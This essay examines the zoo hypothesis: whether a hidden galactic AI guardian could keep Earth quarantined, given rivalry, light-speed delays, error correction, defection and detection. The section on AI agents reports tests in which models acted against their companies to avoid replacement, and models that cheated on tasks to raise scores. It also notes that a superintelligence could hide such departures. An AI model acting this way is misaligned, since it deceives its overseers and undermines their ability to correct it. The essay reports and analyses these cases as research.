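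If sabotage always worked, nobody would build a superintelligence and there would be no guardian. But the saboteurs would have the same problem as those enforcing a quarantine, because a single successful attempt to build one could be enough to defeat them. If each attempt had a 5% chance of succeeding, at least one success in 14 attempts would be more likely than not. Deterrence might keep attempts rare, but a civilization that lasts for millions of years has time for many of them. The possibility of sabotage is therefore a stronger reason to doubt that a guardian would appear soon after the first advanced AI than to doubt that one would ever appear.

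A rival could also catch up through theft. Lifland and colleagues warn that if an AI able to replace human researchers arrives soon, China will probably be able to steal the method for training it, and maybe the model itself. A thief would still need enough computers to use what it stole, so the original builder might keep some advantage.

### What today's developers show

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, measured recent progress for METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. They used time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes half the time. They found that time horizons double about every 3.6 months. If two developers improve at that rate and one is *L* months ahead, its time horizon is longer by a factor of

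2^(*L*/3.6)

A developer with a three-month lead has models that can handle tasks about 1.8 times as long as its rival's can. The best public models reach up to 27 hours on METR's newer, harder tasks with checkable answers, so a developer three months behind would reach about 15 hours. A year's lead would be a factor of 10, and the six-month pause would reduce that to about 3 for Bostrom's cautious developer.

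At present, a three-month lead would mean that a company's AI could handle 27-hour tasks while its rivals' handled 15-hour ones, which doesn't look like enough of an advantage to suppress them. But during an intelligence explosion, the length of task AI can handle would double more quickly. If it doubled every two weeks, a three-month lead would mean handling tasks about 90 times as long.

Equal factors also don't always represent equal advantages. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AIs. Moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AIs than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are a factor of 10. Outside the range from 2 to 30 minutes, difficulty rose fairly steadily with each doubling of task length. A factor of 1.8 may therefore be a similar step in difficulty at most current horizons, but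 we can't tell from it how much power that step would bring.

A contest between superintelligences would also involve tasks without checkable answers. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. A developer could lead in programming without a similar lead in strategy.

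Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the usual extrapolations overstate what AI does in real work. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, he finds that estimates based on METR's results are 33 times the task length OpenAI sees internally and 41 times the length Google sees. If the estimates were too high by the same factor for every developer, the ratio between two developers' task lengths would not change. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal task length has grown much more slowly than the extrapolations predict. If the real doubling time were eight months, for example, a developer with a three-month lead could handle tasks only 1.3 times as long as its rival's.

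All these calculations assume the three-month lead. The joint statement on cryptography is rare evidence of actual leads. In it, Anthropic and OpenAI say that their researchers "separately found" weaknesses in recent months, which suggests that neither company was years ahead of the other in this field. But they are withholding the exact timelines, so the gap might be days or months, and they don't say whether they found the same weaknesses. They also build on much of the same published research. Two builders on different planets wouldn't share that research, so they would be much less likely to make similar discoveries at nearly the same time.

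The aftermath is a small example of rivals agreeing to keep a dangerous secret. Both companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods. In their statement, they also acknowledge that such an arrangement is weak because "American labs are not the only research labs". They cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's warning that slowing legitimate research won't prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. Governments had the same problem with the hydrogen bomb when a magazine worked out the secret they were keeping.

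Leads could grow if AI has begun to speed up its own development. The main evidence for this comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not have surprised it, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues, who write for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, convert this into a 1.7-fold speed-up caused by AI. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%.

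By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report published in October, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development at Google DeepMind, although AI was automating some components. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that in November the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, nonetheless called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in its growing capabilities. Both statements can be true if AI helps with many steps while humans still do the slowest ones, or if the situation changed after the report.

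The AI Futures Project and DeepMind could also both be right, since their evidence comes from different companies. A single winner would then be more likely than if every developer shared the speed-up. If one developer moved at 1.7 times the old pace while another stayed at the old pace, the first would gain more than eight months of ordinary progress on the second every year. But the evidence covers only a short period, and a rival could copy whatever caused the difference.

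Secrecy makes the gaps between AI developers hard to measure. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could accelerate other AI developers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that the recent acceleration becomes clear only when estimates include companies' unreleased models. The gap between two companies' public models may therefore differ a lot from the gap between their best ones. Secrecy also makes deterrence harder, because a state can't time its sabotage well if it doesn't know how far its rival has got.

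### Rivals from elsewhere

Today's AI developers started within a few decades of each other on one planet, while independent civilizations would usually arise much further apart in time. A guardian whose makers beat their competitors by three months could still be 20 million years ahead of the next civilization, using the shorter of the average gaps that follow from Hair's model. If the guardian survived its first contest, later civilizations might be easier to control than its competitors at home, and older powers would be the greater danger.

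Bostrom calls the most powerful of these the cosmic host, an entity or group of entities whose preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale. It might consist of galactic civilizations, superintelligences, gods, or simulators (beings who run our world as a computer simulation). He thinks such a host probably exists, partly because an infinite universe would contain infinitely many advanced civilizations. But nearly all of them would be too far away to send a probe or a message to Earth, and he considers it arguably unlikely that the observable universe contains another civilization.

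Simulators are an exception because they would have access to everything in the world they simulated. If only one party could change the simulation, it could run a zoo without anyone else's cooperation. Bostrom suggests that a simulator might refrain from interfering because the simulation's purpose required it. This is a strong form of the guardian argument, but it applies only if we live in a simulation, and the simulator would still need to control its own staff.

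If several host members could reach Earth, the quarantine would depend on how united they were. Bostrom describes a range from members in open conflict to a fully unified host, which would be a single agency that a local guardian could act for. In a divided host, a member might contact humanity just to frustrate an enemy.

Bostrom offers several reasons why powerful beings might cooperate. Advanced societies might converge on the same values, or AIs that depart from their makers' intentions might mostly end up with similar goals. Beings might also coordinate by predicting each other's choices, without exchanging messages. Even enemies could favour a common rule, just as two countries at war might both want an arbitrator to force them to stop. Each could support a ban on contact, but the first two again depend on everyone having similar motives, and none explains why the shared rule would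 be to leave young civilizations alone. The LessWrong essay *what can we say about the cosmic host* argues that Bostrom's assumptions about what motivates aliens and superintelligences, and about how alike they would think, need better grounding.

Bostrom also suggests that the host may want humanity to build a superintelligence, which could understand and follow the host's norms better than humans can and might be a useful trading partner. The host would therefore probably dislike delays that made humanity much less likely ever to build one. If Bostrom is right, a guardian that sabotaged every attempt on Earth would be defying more powerful beings. It might do better to allow a cooperative superintelligence and prevent only a hostile one, since Bostrom thinks the host might not welcome an antagonistic one.

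The quarantine would then be temporary, as it would be under De Visscher's keeper, who waits for humanity's AI to become worth absorbing. The guardian could leave Earth alone for billions of years while its inhabitants could not build a rival. Once they built a cooperative superintelligence, the guardian could stay hidden from humans only with that machine's consent.

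## Defection and error inside the guardian

To police the Galaxy, even a guardian with no rivals would need copies or delegates near every place where a civilization might arise, and it would have to replace them many times over millions of years. Any of them able to signal Earth could end the quarantine. Sceptics can therefore treat these agents as possible defectors, as Hart treated civilizations. Defenders can reply that machines, unlike civilizations, can copy each other exactly and correct each other's errors.

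### Hanson's ban on colonies

The economist Robin Hanson makes a version of the sceptics' case in *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, although he is not writing about zoos. He expects humanity to form a strong world government within a few centuries to manage problems such as overpopulation, economic competition and drifting values. Interstellar colonies would threaten this arrangement. An independent colony could let its population explode or its values change, and its industries might outcompete those at home. It could also become "grabby", Hanson's term for expanding aggressively and filling space with its descendants. He writes that "allowing just one sustained failure" of this kind can cancel out all the government's successes. The danger grows as colonies multiply, spread further apart and gain better technology.

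Hanson concludes that the government may ban colonization beyond some manageable distance. He considers it plausible but uncertain that aliens are behind some UFO sightings, and thinks that if they are, they must have adopted a similar ban. In *UFOs*, he suggests that a strong central government probably enforces it. In *explaining all the weird ufo aliens*, he adds that a unified civilization could keep such a rule much more easily than one made up of many independent parts. Even one expedition to Earth would be a risk for the authorities at home, because it might go rogue. Unlike the zookeepers of a hidden quarantine, he supposes, these aliens let humans glimpse them so that we will be impressed and follow their rule.

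A guardian that adopted this ban would give up most of its reach. A civilization that stays at home has few distant parts to lose control of, but it has nothing in place to stop a newcomer on the other side of the Galaxy. Barlow's probes would solve this by building a factory at star after star, but each factory would be the kind of outpost that Hanson's government fears. The more of the Galaxy the guardian polices, the more parts it has that could defect. It could instead place a few outposts around the Solar System and ignore everywhere else, but those outposts would have to deal with every message and spacecraft on arrival.

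A single defection is also more dangerous to concealment than to a ban on expansion. A rebel colony has to keep growing for a long time before it does what Hanson fears, and the government might destroy it first. A disloyal part of the guardian could tell humanity everything in an afternoon. One reader of Hanson's post pointed out that people escape even from North Korea, and asked what kind of tyranny could prevent all escapes forever. North Korea's government has survived those escapes, but a single disclosure might be enough to end the guardian's secret.

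Hanson also expects decay at the centre, because he argues that complex systems decay unless competitors replace the ones that have become rigid. He expects a government without competitors to keep adding new rules to old ones for millions of years. Its distant officials would send home cheerful reports whatever was happening, and would be afraid to make big decisions. Such a guardian might fail to notice a breach even if it had no rebels. However, Hanson's examples, which include secure empires and monopolies, are human. Bostrom warns against assuming that a singleton would have the faults of large human bureaucracies, such as rigidity and lack of imagination, though he allows that some would.

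### Supervision at the speed of light

An outpost 25 light-years from its headquarters waits 50 years for the answer to a question, and one 65,000 light-years away, the distance in Forgan's example, waits 130,000 years. The outpost therefore has to make nearly all its decisions alone, and headquarters learns of a mistake long after it happened.

Headquarters also cannot stop a disloyal outpost's message once it is on its way to Earth. News of the message first has to reach headquarters, and then the response has to reach Earth. If *d* is the distance between two places, geometry requires that

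*d*(outpost, headquarters) + *d*(headquarters, Earth) ≥ *d*(outpost, Earth)

Nothing travels faster than light, so a response from headquarters can never overtake a radio message that an outpost sends to Earth. Suppose the outpost is 100 light-years from Earth and headquarters is 1,000 light-years from both. The message reaches Earth after 100 years. The response arrives after 2,000, because news of the message takes 1,000 years to reach headquarters and the response takes another 1,000 to reach Earth. To prevent the breach, the guardian needs a supervisor beside the outpost, or guards near Earth who already have their orders.

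JordanStone (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, but starts from a different worry, that one colony among millions might release something able to destroy a galactic civilization, such as self-replicating weapons. JordanStone proposes a superintelligence that watches the entire galaxy. Because of the delays, it would probably have to be a group of superintelligences that coordinate but act independently. Each would need enough power to stop anything in its neighbourhood, and the authority to use it without asking. Such a guardian would be much like the club of civilizations in the original zoo hypothesis, except that all its members start with the same instructions.

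Despite that common start, the local guardians may diverge if they learn. Suppose each one improves its software once a year and tells the others. Two guardians 65,000 light-years apart would only ever know each other's software as it was 65,000 updates ago, and each might since have made changes that the other would have rejected. The guardian could forbid updates, but its outposts would then be using software millions of years old to deal with new civilizations, which might have superintelligences of their own.

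### A million parts

Suppose a guardian has a million subsystems, and each has a one-in-a-billion chance per year of causing an uncorrected breach. The expected number of breaches in 1,000 years is one. If the subsystems fail independently, the chance of no breach is 37%, the same as for any group of independent parties with one expected defection.

For a guardian with a million subsystems to have even odds of avoiding a breach for a million years, each subsystem could fail at most about once in 1.4 trillion years. Over a billion years, the limit is once in 1.4 quadrillion years. A million is a modest number of subsystems for a galactic guardian. If it had one for each of 100 billion stars, a yearly failure rate of one in a billion per subsystem would produce about a hundred breaches a year.

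JordanStone argues that any unlikely event becomes near-certain with enough time and actors, and puts the chance that someone in a galactic civilization eventually sets off such a disaster at "effectively 100%". That follows if the yearly risk never falls towards zero. But a guardian could learn from its near misses. If the one with a million subsystems cut its failure rate by 90% every thousand years, the expected number of breaches would never exceed about 1.11, so the quarantine would have a 33% chance of lasting forever. Nearly all the risk would come early, so the guardian would have a reason to become reliable before it spreads.

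### How to keep a goal for a trillion years

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman give the most detailed argument that a machine could be this reliable. It starts with storage. A computer can keep several copies of a file in different places, compare them regularly, and restore any copy that differs from the majority. If each copy has a probability *p* of becoming corrupted in a year, the probability that at least two out of three do so is

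3*p*² − 2*p*³

With a *p* of one in 1,000, this comes to about three in a million. With nine copies that fail independently and are compared every year, the majority would stay correct for about 8 trillion years on average, so a stored goal could outlast most of the stars now shining.

People cannot write down everything they value, so written instructions would leave many cases unclear. Finnveden and colleagues would therefore also store whole minds, such as AI systems or digital emulations of human brains, which an institution could consult about what the instructions meant. The institution could also check its working AIs against the stored originals and reset any that had drifted, as in Forethought's example of the reloaded constitutional enforcer.

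The guardian would also have to be safe from outsiders. Finnveden and colleagues imagine that most of the world's economic and military powers set up the institution and give it the means to defend itself. They therefore assume the guardian's dominance and explain how its purpose could last.

Stored minds would also help with the delays. Two outposts on opposite sides of the Galaxy could consult identical copies of a founding mind, and would often reach the same judgment without exchanging a message. The civilizations in Ball's zoo cannot do this, because they cannot ask their neighbours' founders what they agreed to.

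Hanson disputes a similar argument in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, his review of the philosopher William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*. He points out that firms, cities and nations can outlive any person, yet their values often change a great deal. Software does not die either, but people change what it does, and it "consistently rots". These examples show that a long life is not enough to keep values stable, but they are less effective against Finnveden and colleagues, who also rely on error correction.

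However, old software often stops working even though every bit is intact, because the machines, users and other programs around it have changed. A guardian's rule could fail in the same way. If its makers told it to hide from humans, it might later have to decide whether "humans" includes human minds running on computers, or an AI that humans had built. The stored founders could rule on this, but only after learning about things they had never imagined, and learning might change them. If the guardian then reset them, they would face the next hard case without that experience.

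A guardian could avoid this trade-off if its goals were separate from the rest of its mind, since it could then learn freely while error correction protected the goals. Hanson says there are many good reasons to doubt that advanced AIs would have this "value modularity". Today's AI models lack it, because their skills and inclinations depend on the same billions of numbers, which training adjusts together. Finnveden and colleagues' argument that a mind can be preserved does not depend on this separation, because the whole mind can be stored. Letting the mind grow without changing what it wants would require either the separation or a great deal of careful testing.

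### Faults that every copy shares

Voting among copies works so well because two copies seldom fail at the same moment. If something makes them fail together, extra copies are much less useful. The table gives the yearly chance that a majority fails when each copy has a one-in-1,000 chance of failing. In the last column, a tenth of each copy's failures come from a cause that affects all the copies at once.

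| Copies that vote | All failures independent | A tenth of failures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 330,000 | 1 in 9,800 |
| 5 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10,000 |
| 9 | 1 in 8 trillion | 1 in 10,000 |

Adding copies cannot reduce the chance of failure below one in 10,000 a year, which is the chance of a shared failure. The majority would then stay correct for about 10,000 years on average instead of 8 trillion. For the guardian to have an even chance of lasting a billion years, shared failures could occur no more than about once in 1.4 billion years on average.

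Engineers know this problem well. The first Ariane 5 rocket, launched in 1996, had a backup for its navigation unit, but both units ran the same software. The same error shut down the backup and, a fraction of a second later, the main unit, and the rocket broke up less than a minute after launch. Using different designs helps, but less than one might hope. In an experiment that computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson published in 1986, students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification. In a million tests, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

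A guardian could also use a variety of minds. Bostrom suggests that a superintelligent singleton might deliberately increase its internal diversity if that helped it reach its goals. AIs with different designs would be less likely to share a blind spot, but they might interpret the rule differently, and a minority that thought humanity ought to know the truth could defect. Identical copies would agree more often, but they would also be more likely to make the same mistakes.

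The hardest shared fault to fix would be a mistake in the original goal. Suppose the makers meant the quarantine to be permanent, but wrote a rule that allowed the guardian to answer any civilization that sincerely asked whether it was alone. Every copy would contain the same loophole, and error correction would preserve it. Bostrom argues more generally that when one state adopts a ruinous policy, others can overtake it, invade it or set a better example, but a singleton that goes bad has no other states to correct it.

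Voting also protects only decisions that the guardian puts to a vote. If three copies each had a transmitter and a 0.1% chance of misusing it, the chance that at least one did so would be about 0.3%, three times the risk from a single copy. The guardian would have to build transmitters that worked only with majority approval and prevent any part of itself from building another kind. That would be difficult if its outposts resembled Barlow's factories, which can make complete spacecraft from local rock and ice.

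### Why bodies get cancer

Cancer, one of Tegmark's examples of cheating that a higher level punishes, is a good test of whether common interests are enough to prevent defection. An animal's cells normally descend from one fertilized egg and have nearly the same genes, which most of them can pass on only by helping the whole body reproduce. Some cells still become cancerous, even though they have more in common than independent civilizations usually would.

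*Cancer across the tree of life* (Aktipis, Boddy and colleagues, 2015) describes five ways a body needs its cells to cooperate: they have to limit their growth, die when they should, do specialized jobs, share resources and maintain their surroundings. Cancer cells break these rules. Complex multicellular life has evolved independently at least seven times, and the survey found cells that abandon their specialized jobs in every form of multicellular life, so the problem is not peculiar to humans.

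Aktipis and colleagues use "cheating" for any breakdown of shared rules that gives a cell an advantage, whether or not the cell has a strategy. Cancer can start with a copying error, without any decision by the cell, and if the altered cells multiply faster than their neighbours, their descendants take over. An error in the guardian could likewise turn a loyal part into one that deliberately broke the rule. Inflammation, a part of the body's immune response, often helps tumours grow, and a corrupted part of the guardian might similarly be able to exploit the guardian's own security systems.

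Large animals show how well a body can suppress its defectors. An elephant has roughly 200,000 times as many cells as a mouse, and Lynch (2025), in *Peto's paradox revisited (revisited, revisited, revisited, and revisited yet again)*, asks how such animals survive when one rogue cell can start a cancer. This puzzle is called Peto's paradox, after the epidemiologist Richard Peto. Biologists disagree about whether it still exists. Butler, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for Peto's paradox in terrestrial vertebrates*, compared 263 species of amphibians, birds, mammals and reptiles and found that larger species do get more cancer.

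Critics objected that this does not dispel the paradox. Compton, Vincze and colleagues (2025) point out in *Paradoxical indeed* that Peto predicted risk should rise with the total number of cells. Simons (2025) adds in *Peto's paradox's relevance is off the scale* that the predicted rise is enormous, so a small rise does not refute the paradox. The dispute is partly about how to define the paradox. Butler and colleagues also found that larger birds and mammals get less cancer than expected from their size.

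Their explanation is that better control of cell growth evolved along with body size. Bird and mammal species whose ancestors went through more rapid changes in size had less cancer than others of the same size. In the Asian elephant, this history goes with a 56% reduction in predicted cancer, which gives it about the risk expected of an animal a tenth its size, such as a tiger. For a fruit bat 30,000 times smaller than the elephant, the reduction is only 12%. Elephants also have about 20 copies of TP53, a gene that suppresses tumours. A system with more parts therefore need not have proportionally more successful defectors if its defences also improve.

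Human bodies already achieve a level of reliability that would be useful to a guardian. A person has roughly 30 trillion cells, and the World Health Organization's cancer agency estimates that about one person in five develops cancer. Even excluding red blood cells, which cannot become cancerous, each cell's chance of starting a cancer during a person's lifetime is less than one in ten trillion. If each of a guardian's million subsystems had a one-in-ten-trillion chance of causing a breach every 70 years, the guardian would have a better than 99% chance of lasting a million years without a breach, and about a 24% chance of lasting a billion.

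But evolution achieved this reliability by letting badly protected animals die, over hundreds of millions of years. A guardian that lost its quarantine at the first serious failure could not learn that way, though it might practise in simulations or on uninhabited planets. However, machines can copy information far more accurately than cells can, and a guardian could refuse to let any altered part reproduce, so a fault could not spread by multiplying as a tumour does. Animals leave most of their accumulated damage behind by starting each generation from a single cell, and a guardian could get the same kind of fresh start from stored originals.

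The guardian's makers would struggle to know in advance whether its defences were good enough. Aktipis and colleagues report more than 380 post-mortem examinations of laboratory naked mole rats without a single malignant tumour. Finding no cases in 380 gives 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 0.8%, and veterinarians described the first cancers in the species the following year. The makers would need about three trillion trials without a failure to show, with the same confidence, that a subsystem fails less than once in a trillion trials.

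### AI agents that depart from their instructions

Current AI systems provide some evidence about how machines fail. In 2025 Anthropic reported on tests in which 16 leading models from several developers worked as agents in invented companies. Some acted against the company's interests when that was the only way to avoid replacement or reach their assigned goal. METR reported the same year that some new models had cheated on its programming tasks to get better scores. When METR asked one of them afterwards whether the user had intended this, the model answered no. In 2026 developers and outside testers continued to report agents departing from their instructions.

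These failures resemble the shared faults more than the independent ones. Every copy of a model has the same learned weights, so if training gives one copy a tendency to cheat, all the others have it too. A vote among a thousand copies would not reliably prevent the cheating. A different model might notice it, but if its developer trained it in a similar way, it might cheat on the same tasks.

Still, the reports are weak evidence about a superintelligence. Anthropic built its scenarios to provoke bad behaviour and said it had not seen such behaviour in real use, so the results do not show how often models fail in normal use. Developers also change their training methods often, and a guardian's makers might use different ones. A superintelligence would probably understand its makers' intentions better than today's models do, and could check its own parts more thoroughly. It would also be better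 at hiding a departure from those intentions, and the model that METR questioned shows that a system can understand what people want and still not do it.

An AI that departs from its developers' intentions has not necessarily split into factions. All its copies might share the same unintended goal and cooperate perfectly in pursuing it. If that goal included leaving Earth alone and staying hidden, the quarantine could hold even though the developers had wanted something else. Otherwise, there might never be a quarantine, however well the copies cooperated.

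## Whether a single breach ends a quarantine

A breach ends a hidden quarantine only if people find out about it. Somebody has to notice the evidence and recognize it as artificial, other people have to believe it, and the news has to spread before the keepers can suppress it. Any of these steps can fail, even if the keepers do nothing. Critics of the zoo hypothesis and defenders of a guardian often assume, however, that the first breach would end the quarantine. Forgan calls the hypothesis a "soft" answer to the Fermi paradox because only one civilization has to break the treaty.

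### From breach to discovery

It would be easy to overlook a machine in the Solar System. Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu (2011), in *On the likelihood of non-terrestrial artifacts in the Solar System*, assumed that an interstellar probe would be 1 to 10 metres across and asked how sure we can be that none is here. Suppose a region is as likely as not to contain a probe, and that people have searched a fraction *v* of it in enough detail to see one. If they found nothing, the probability that the region is empty is

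1/(2 − *v*)

If a region has a 50% chance of containing no alien probe, searching half of it and finding none raises that chance to only 67%. In 2011 Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu put the chance at no more than about 65% for the Moon and about 50% for Mars. Searches had covered at most a thousandth of the volume of the asteroid belt and beyond, so they barely changed the probability there. Spacecraft have since mapped more of the Moon, but from orbit a ten-metre probe looks much like a ten-metre boulder. A careless visitor could therefore have abandoned a machine in the asteroid belt without ending the quarantine.

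People can also see evidence without understanding it. Ball compares humans to ants in Manhattan that have no idea what it means when somebody steps on them. Crawford quotes a passage from Stanisław Lem's novel *Fiasco* in which astrophysicists have so many hypotheses that they can explain any emission from space without aliens, and each new theory makes a real signal harder to authenticate. Crawford doubts that such failures of recognition could hide everything, because people would recognize many alien activities immediately and some civilizations may want us to find them. A defector who wanted to talk could broadcast in English, so these failures protect a quarantine much better from accidents than from defectors.

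A witness who does understand what they saw may not be believed. *Aliens on Earth. Are reports of close encounters correct?*, a playful paper dated April 1, imagines a quarantine that survives many defectors for this reason. In a million-year-old civilization absorbed in its own social life, only misfits would bother to travel between the stars. They would turn up on Earth alone and behave strangely, and scientists would dismiss the people who met them. The paper adds that scientists censor themselves because they fear ridicule and the loss of grants. Ball has said that a piece of an alien craft, or a body, would persuade sceptics if it were good enough to convince the National Academy of Sciences.

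Finally, for a breach to end the quarantine, the news has to get out. A guardian might suppress a finding that only one laboratory knew about, but it would have much more trouble suppressing a radio signal that any observatory could check. The International Academy of Astronautics' declaration of principles requires discoverers to report evidence of extraterrestrial intelligence to the UN Secretary-General. Crawford points out that such rules are voluntary and unenforceable, but a scientist who ignored them would be more likely to tell a newspaper than to keep quiet.

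### When containment can replace compliance

Let *m* be the number of breaches we expect over the life of the quarantine, and let *c* be the chance that any one of them comes to nothing, whether because the keepers stop it or because people overlook or disbelieve it. If breaches happen independently, the expected number that get through is *m*(1 − *c*), and the probability that none does is

exp(−*m*(1 − *c*))

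If 20 breaches are expected and none are contained, the quarantine has about one chance in 485 million of surviving. If 95% of breaches are contained, the chance is 37%, and if 99% are, it is 82%.

| Expected breaches | 90% contained | 95% contained | 99% contained | 99.9% contained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 61% | 78% | 95% | 99.5% |
| 20 | 14% | 37% | 82% | 98% |
| 100 | less than 0.01% | 0.7% | 37% | 90% |
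| 1,000 | practically zero | practically zero | less than 0.01% | 37% |

A quarantine therefore doesn't need universal compliance if containment is good enough. Halving the number of breaches improves the keepers' odds as much as halving the share that get through. The keepers also don't have to contain every breach themselves, because a breach can fail at any of four steps (noticing, recognition, belief and spread). If a breach had a one-in-three chance of passing each step, only one in 81 would get through, and a quarantine with 20 expected breaches would have a 78% chance of surviving.

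These figures probably overstate the keepers' chances, because evidence that people overlook doesn't disappear. An abandoned probe stays in its orbit, and a strange signal stays in an observatory's archive. Suppose the Solar System holds 100 such traces, and each year there is a one-in-10,000 chance for each trace that somebody understands what it is. The secret then has only a 37% chance of lasting a century, even with no new breaches. The traces also aren't independent, since a better instrument could reveal many of them at once, and a single confirmed find would send scientists back to the reports they had rejected.

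Active containment can also force a guardian to give up non-interference to preserve concealment. To hide a discovery after someone has made it, the guardian would have to destroy samples, discredit witnesses or, like Tegmark's gatekeeper, alter people's memories. A guardian that wants to maintain both conditions has to stop breaches before they reach the population or rely on humans to miss them.

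### An embargo that leaks on purpose

The atmospheric scientist James Deardorff proposed in 1986 that extraterrestrials keep a "leaky" embargo around Earth, in which the leaks are deliberate. He returned to the idea with Haisch and other colleagues in *Inflation-Theory Implications for Extraterrestrial Visitation* (2005). They argue that if extraterrestrials stay hidden to spare humanity a shock, they only postpone it until they reveal themselves. To avoid the shock, they would have to let people get used to them gradually. Deardorff and colleagues think the extraterrestrials have been doing this since at least 1947 through UFO sightings, which convince a few witnesses at a time but never last long enough in a prominent place for the news media to gather.

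On this view the keepers choose how much to show, so most sightings are not breaches. Each staged sighting would still risk leaving undeniable proof. If the keepers had staged 100 a year since 1947, each with a one-in-10,000 chance of leaving such proof, they would have had only a 45% chance of avoiding it until now. Even a gentle programme is interference if it is meant to change how humans think about their place in the universe.

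Ball's list of possible answers includes looser versions of the zoo. In one, only a few extraterrestrial scientists study humanity, and the rest of their civilization has never heard of us. In another, the visitors occasionally dabble in human affairs, and his 1985 version noted that UFOs might be their representatives. Ball thought the most likely answer was some combination, with one civilization watching closely while others did something else. But by 2004 he thought UFOs had nothing to do with extraterrestrials, and added that he would be delighted if somebody proved him wrong.

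Versions like these can fit almost any evidence. Their defenders can take a vivid sighting as a leak in the embargo and a lack of good photographs as a sign that the keepers are careful. Deardorff and colleagues suspect that the visitors' caution "may be no accident". But if a leaky embargo and an absence of visitors would both produce the same stream of ambiguous reports, we can't use those reports to work out which is true, however many we collect. The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Fermi's Paradox*, calls the leaky version "clearly problematic". Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu object to any hypothesis of deliberate concealment on similar grounds. They compare such ideas to a system of faith, because we can credit superior beings with any hiding method we can imagine. They confine their own analysis to probes that nobody is trying to hide.

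Deardorff and colleagues answer that their version is easier to test than a perfect zoo, because scientists can study sightings. Their best evidence is a Battelle Memorial Institute study of 3,201 reports from 1947 to 1952. Among the sightings they rated excellent, its analysts could not explain 38% of the military ones and 30% of the civilian ones, compared with about 20% and 15% among those they rated poor. Deardorff and colleagues argue that if all the sightings were mistakes, better reports should have been easier to explain. That is a fair point, but the pattern may instead come from how analysts classify reports. They can set a vague report aside for lack of information, but they must record a detailed report that matches nothing familiar as unknown.

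One test of gradual disclosure is whether the evidence improves as the programme advances. Nearly eighty years after 1947, far more people carry cameras, yet most scientists are no closer to being convinced. Deardorff could reply that the programme is slow, but without a timetable, the same reply would work just as well in another eighty years.

Crawford gives three reasons for not treating unidentified anomalous phenomena (the official term for UFOs) as alien technology. Nothing logically connects an unexplained object with extraterrestrials, there is no persuasive evidence that any of the objects are theirs, and visitors on Earth today would imply a Galaxy full of technological life, for which there is no other sign. The third reason is the weakest against the zoo hypothesis, because keepers who hide themselves would also hide the other signs, and a single old civilization with many probes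 could explain visitors even if the Galaxy weren't crowded. The first two reasons are enough here, because a sighting can't count as a breach until someone shows that it involved the keepers. Crawford still wants scientists to study the phenomena in case they reveal something new.

Philosophers have also defended the opposite view. Lane (2025), in *The extraterrestrial hypothesis*, argues that academics are wrong to treat the idea of an alien presence on Earth as taboo. Lane says the common objection that nobody would travel so far only to hide overlooks many of the motives and methods aliens might have. This is a reason to keep the possibility open, but it doesn't make any particular sighting evidence of a breach.

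### Heat that nobody can switch off

Containment also has to deal with leaks, which would happen even if every civilization obeyed the rule.

Waste heat is the hardest to avoid. Nearly all the energy a machine uses ends up as heat, which it has to radiate away to avoid overheating. A civilization that surrounded stars with swarms of solar collectors, known as Dyson spheres, would therefore dim their visible light and add an infrared glow. Wright and colleagues have spent more than a decade looking for that glow in other galaxies. In the latest paper in their series, which Olivia Curtis led in 2026, they modelled the stars, dust and black holes of 129 nearby galaxies and found that adding Dyson spheres did not better explain the light from any of them. When they tested the method by adding artificial signals to the data, they could detect swarms that captured as little as 4 to 5% of the starlight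 in galaxies with little star formation. For galaxies of that kind without a bright active core, the typical upper limit on warm swarms was below 0.3%.

A civilization trying to use its whole galaxy would exceed that limit, but a guardian that used little power could stay far below it. In a galaxy as bright as the Milky Way, 0.3% of the starlight is roughly the output of a hundred million Suns. A guardian with a million outposts, each using as much power as humanity does now, would need about a twenty-millionth of the output of one Sun.

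Even a large source might go unrecognized. *Project Hephaistos* (2026) describes James Webb Space Telescope observations of two candidate Dyson spheres. Young stars wrapped in dust can produce the same infrared excess as a Dyson sphere, and other astronomers have suggested that some candidates are distant galaxies full of hot dust. Keepers might also make their heat harder to find by running their machines colder. According to *Slysh haloes* (2026), a civilization trying to get the most computing from a limited energy supply would let its waste heat fall to very low temperatures, shifting it from infrared to submillimetre wavelengths. A suitable telescope could still find the heat, and hiding it this way takes a lot of material. The power radiated by a given area depends on the fourth power of its temperature, so a machine cooled from 300 kelvins, about room temperature, to 30 kelvins needs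 10,000 times as much surface to radiate the same power.

### Light from before the rule

In *The Zoo Hypothesis: Objections*, a 2024 blog post, the science fiction writer James Cambias argues that the keepers of a quarantine would be visible, because nobody can hide a home system that operates on the scale required. He assumes that they have to surround the protected region with ships or guard posts and cannot travel faster than light. Suppose they live 1,000 light-years from Earth and the region extends 50 light-years around us. Their ships have to travel 1,050 light-years to guard its far side, so light that left home with the ships reaches Earth at least 50 years before the last guard is in place. At a tenth of the speed of light, the trip would take 10,500 years, and by the time it ended Earth would have received 9,500 years of light from a civilization that was already launching starships.

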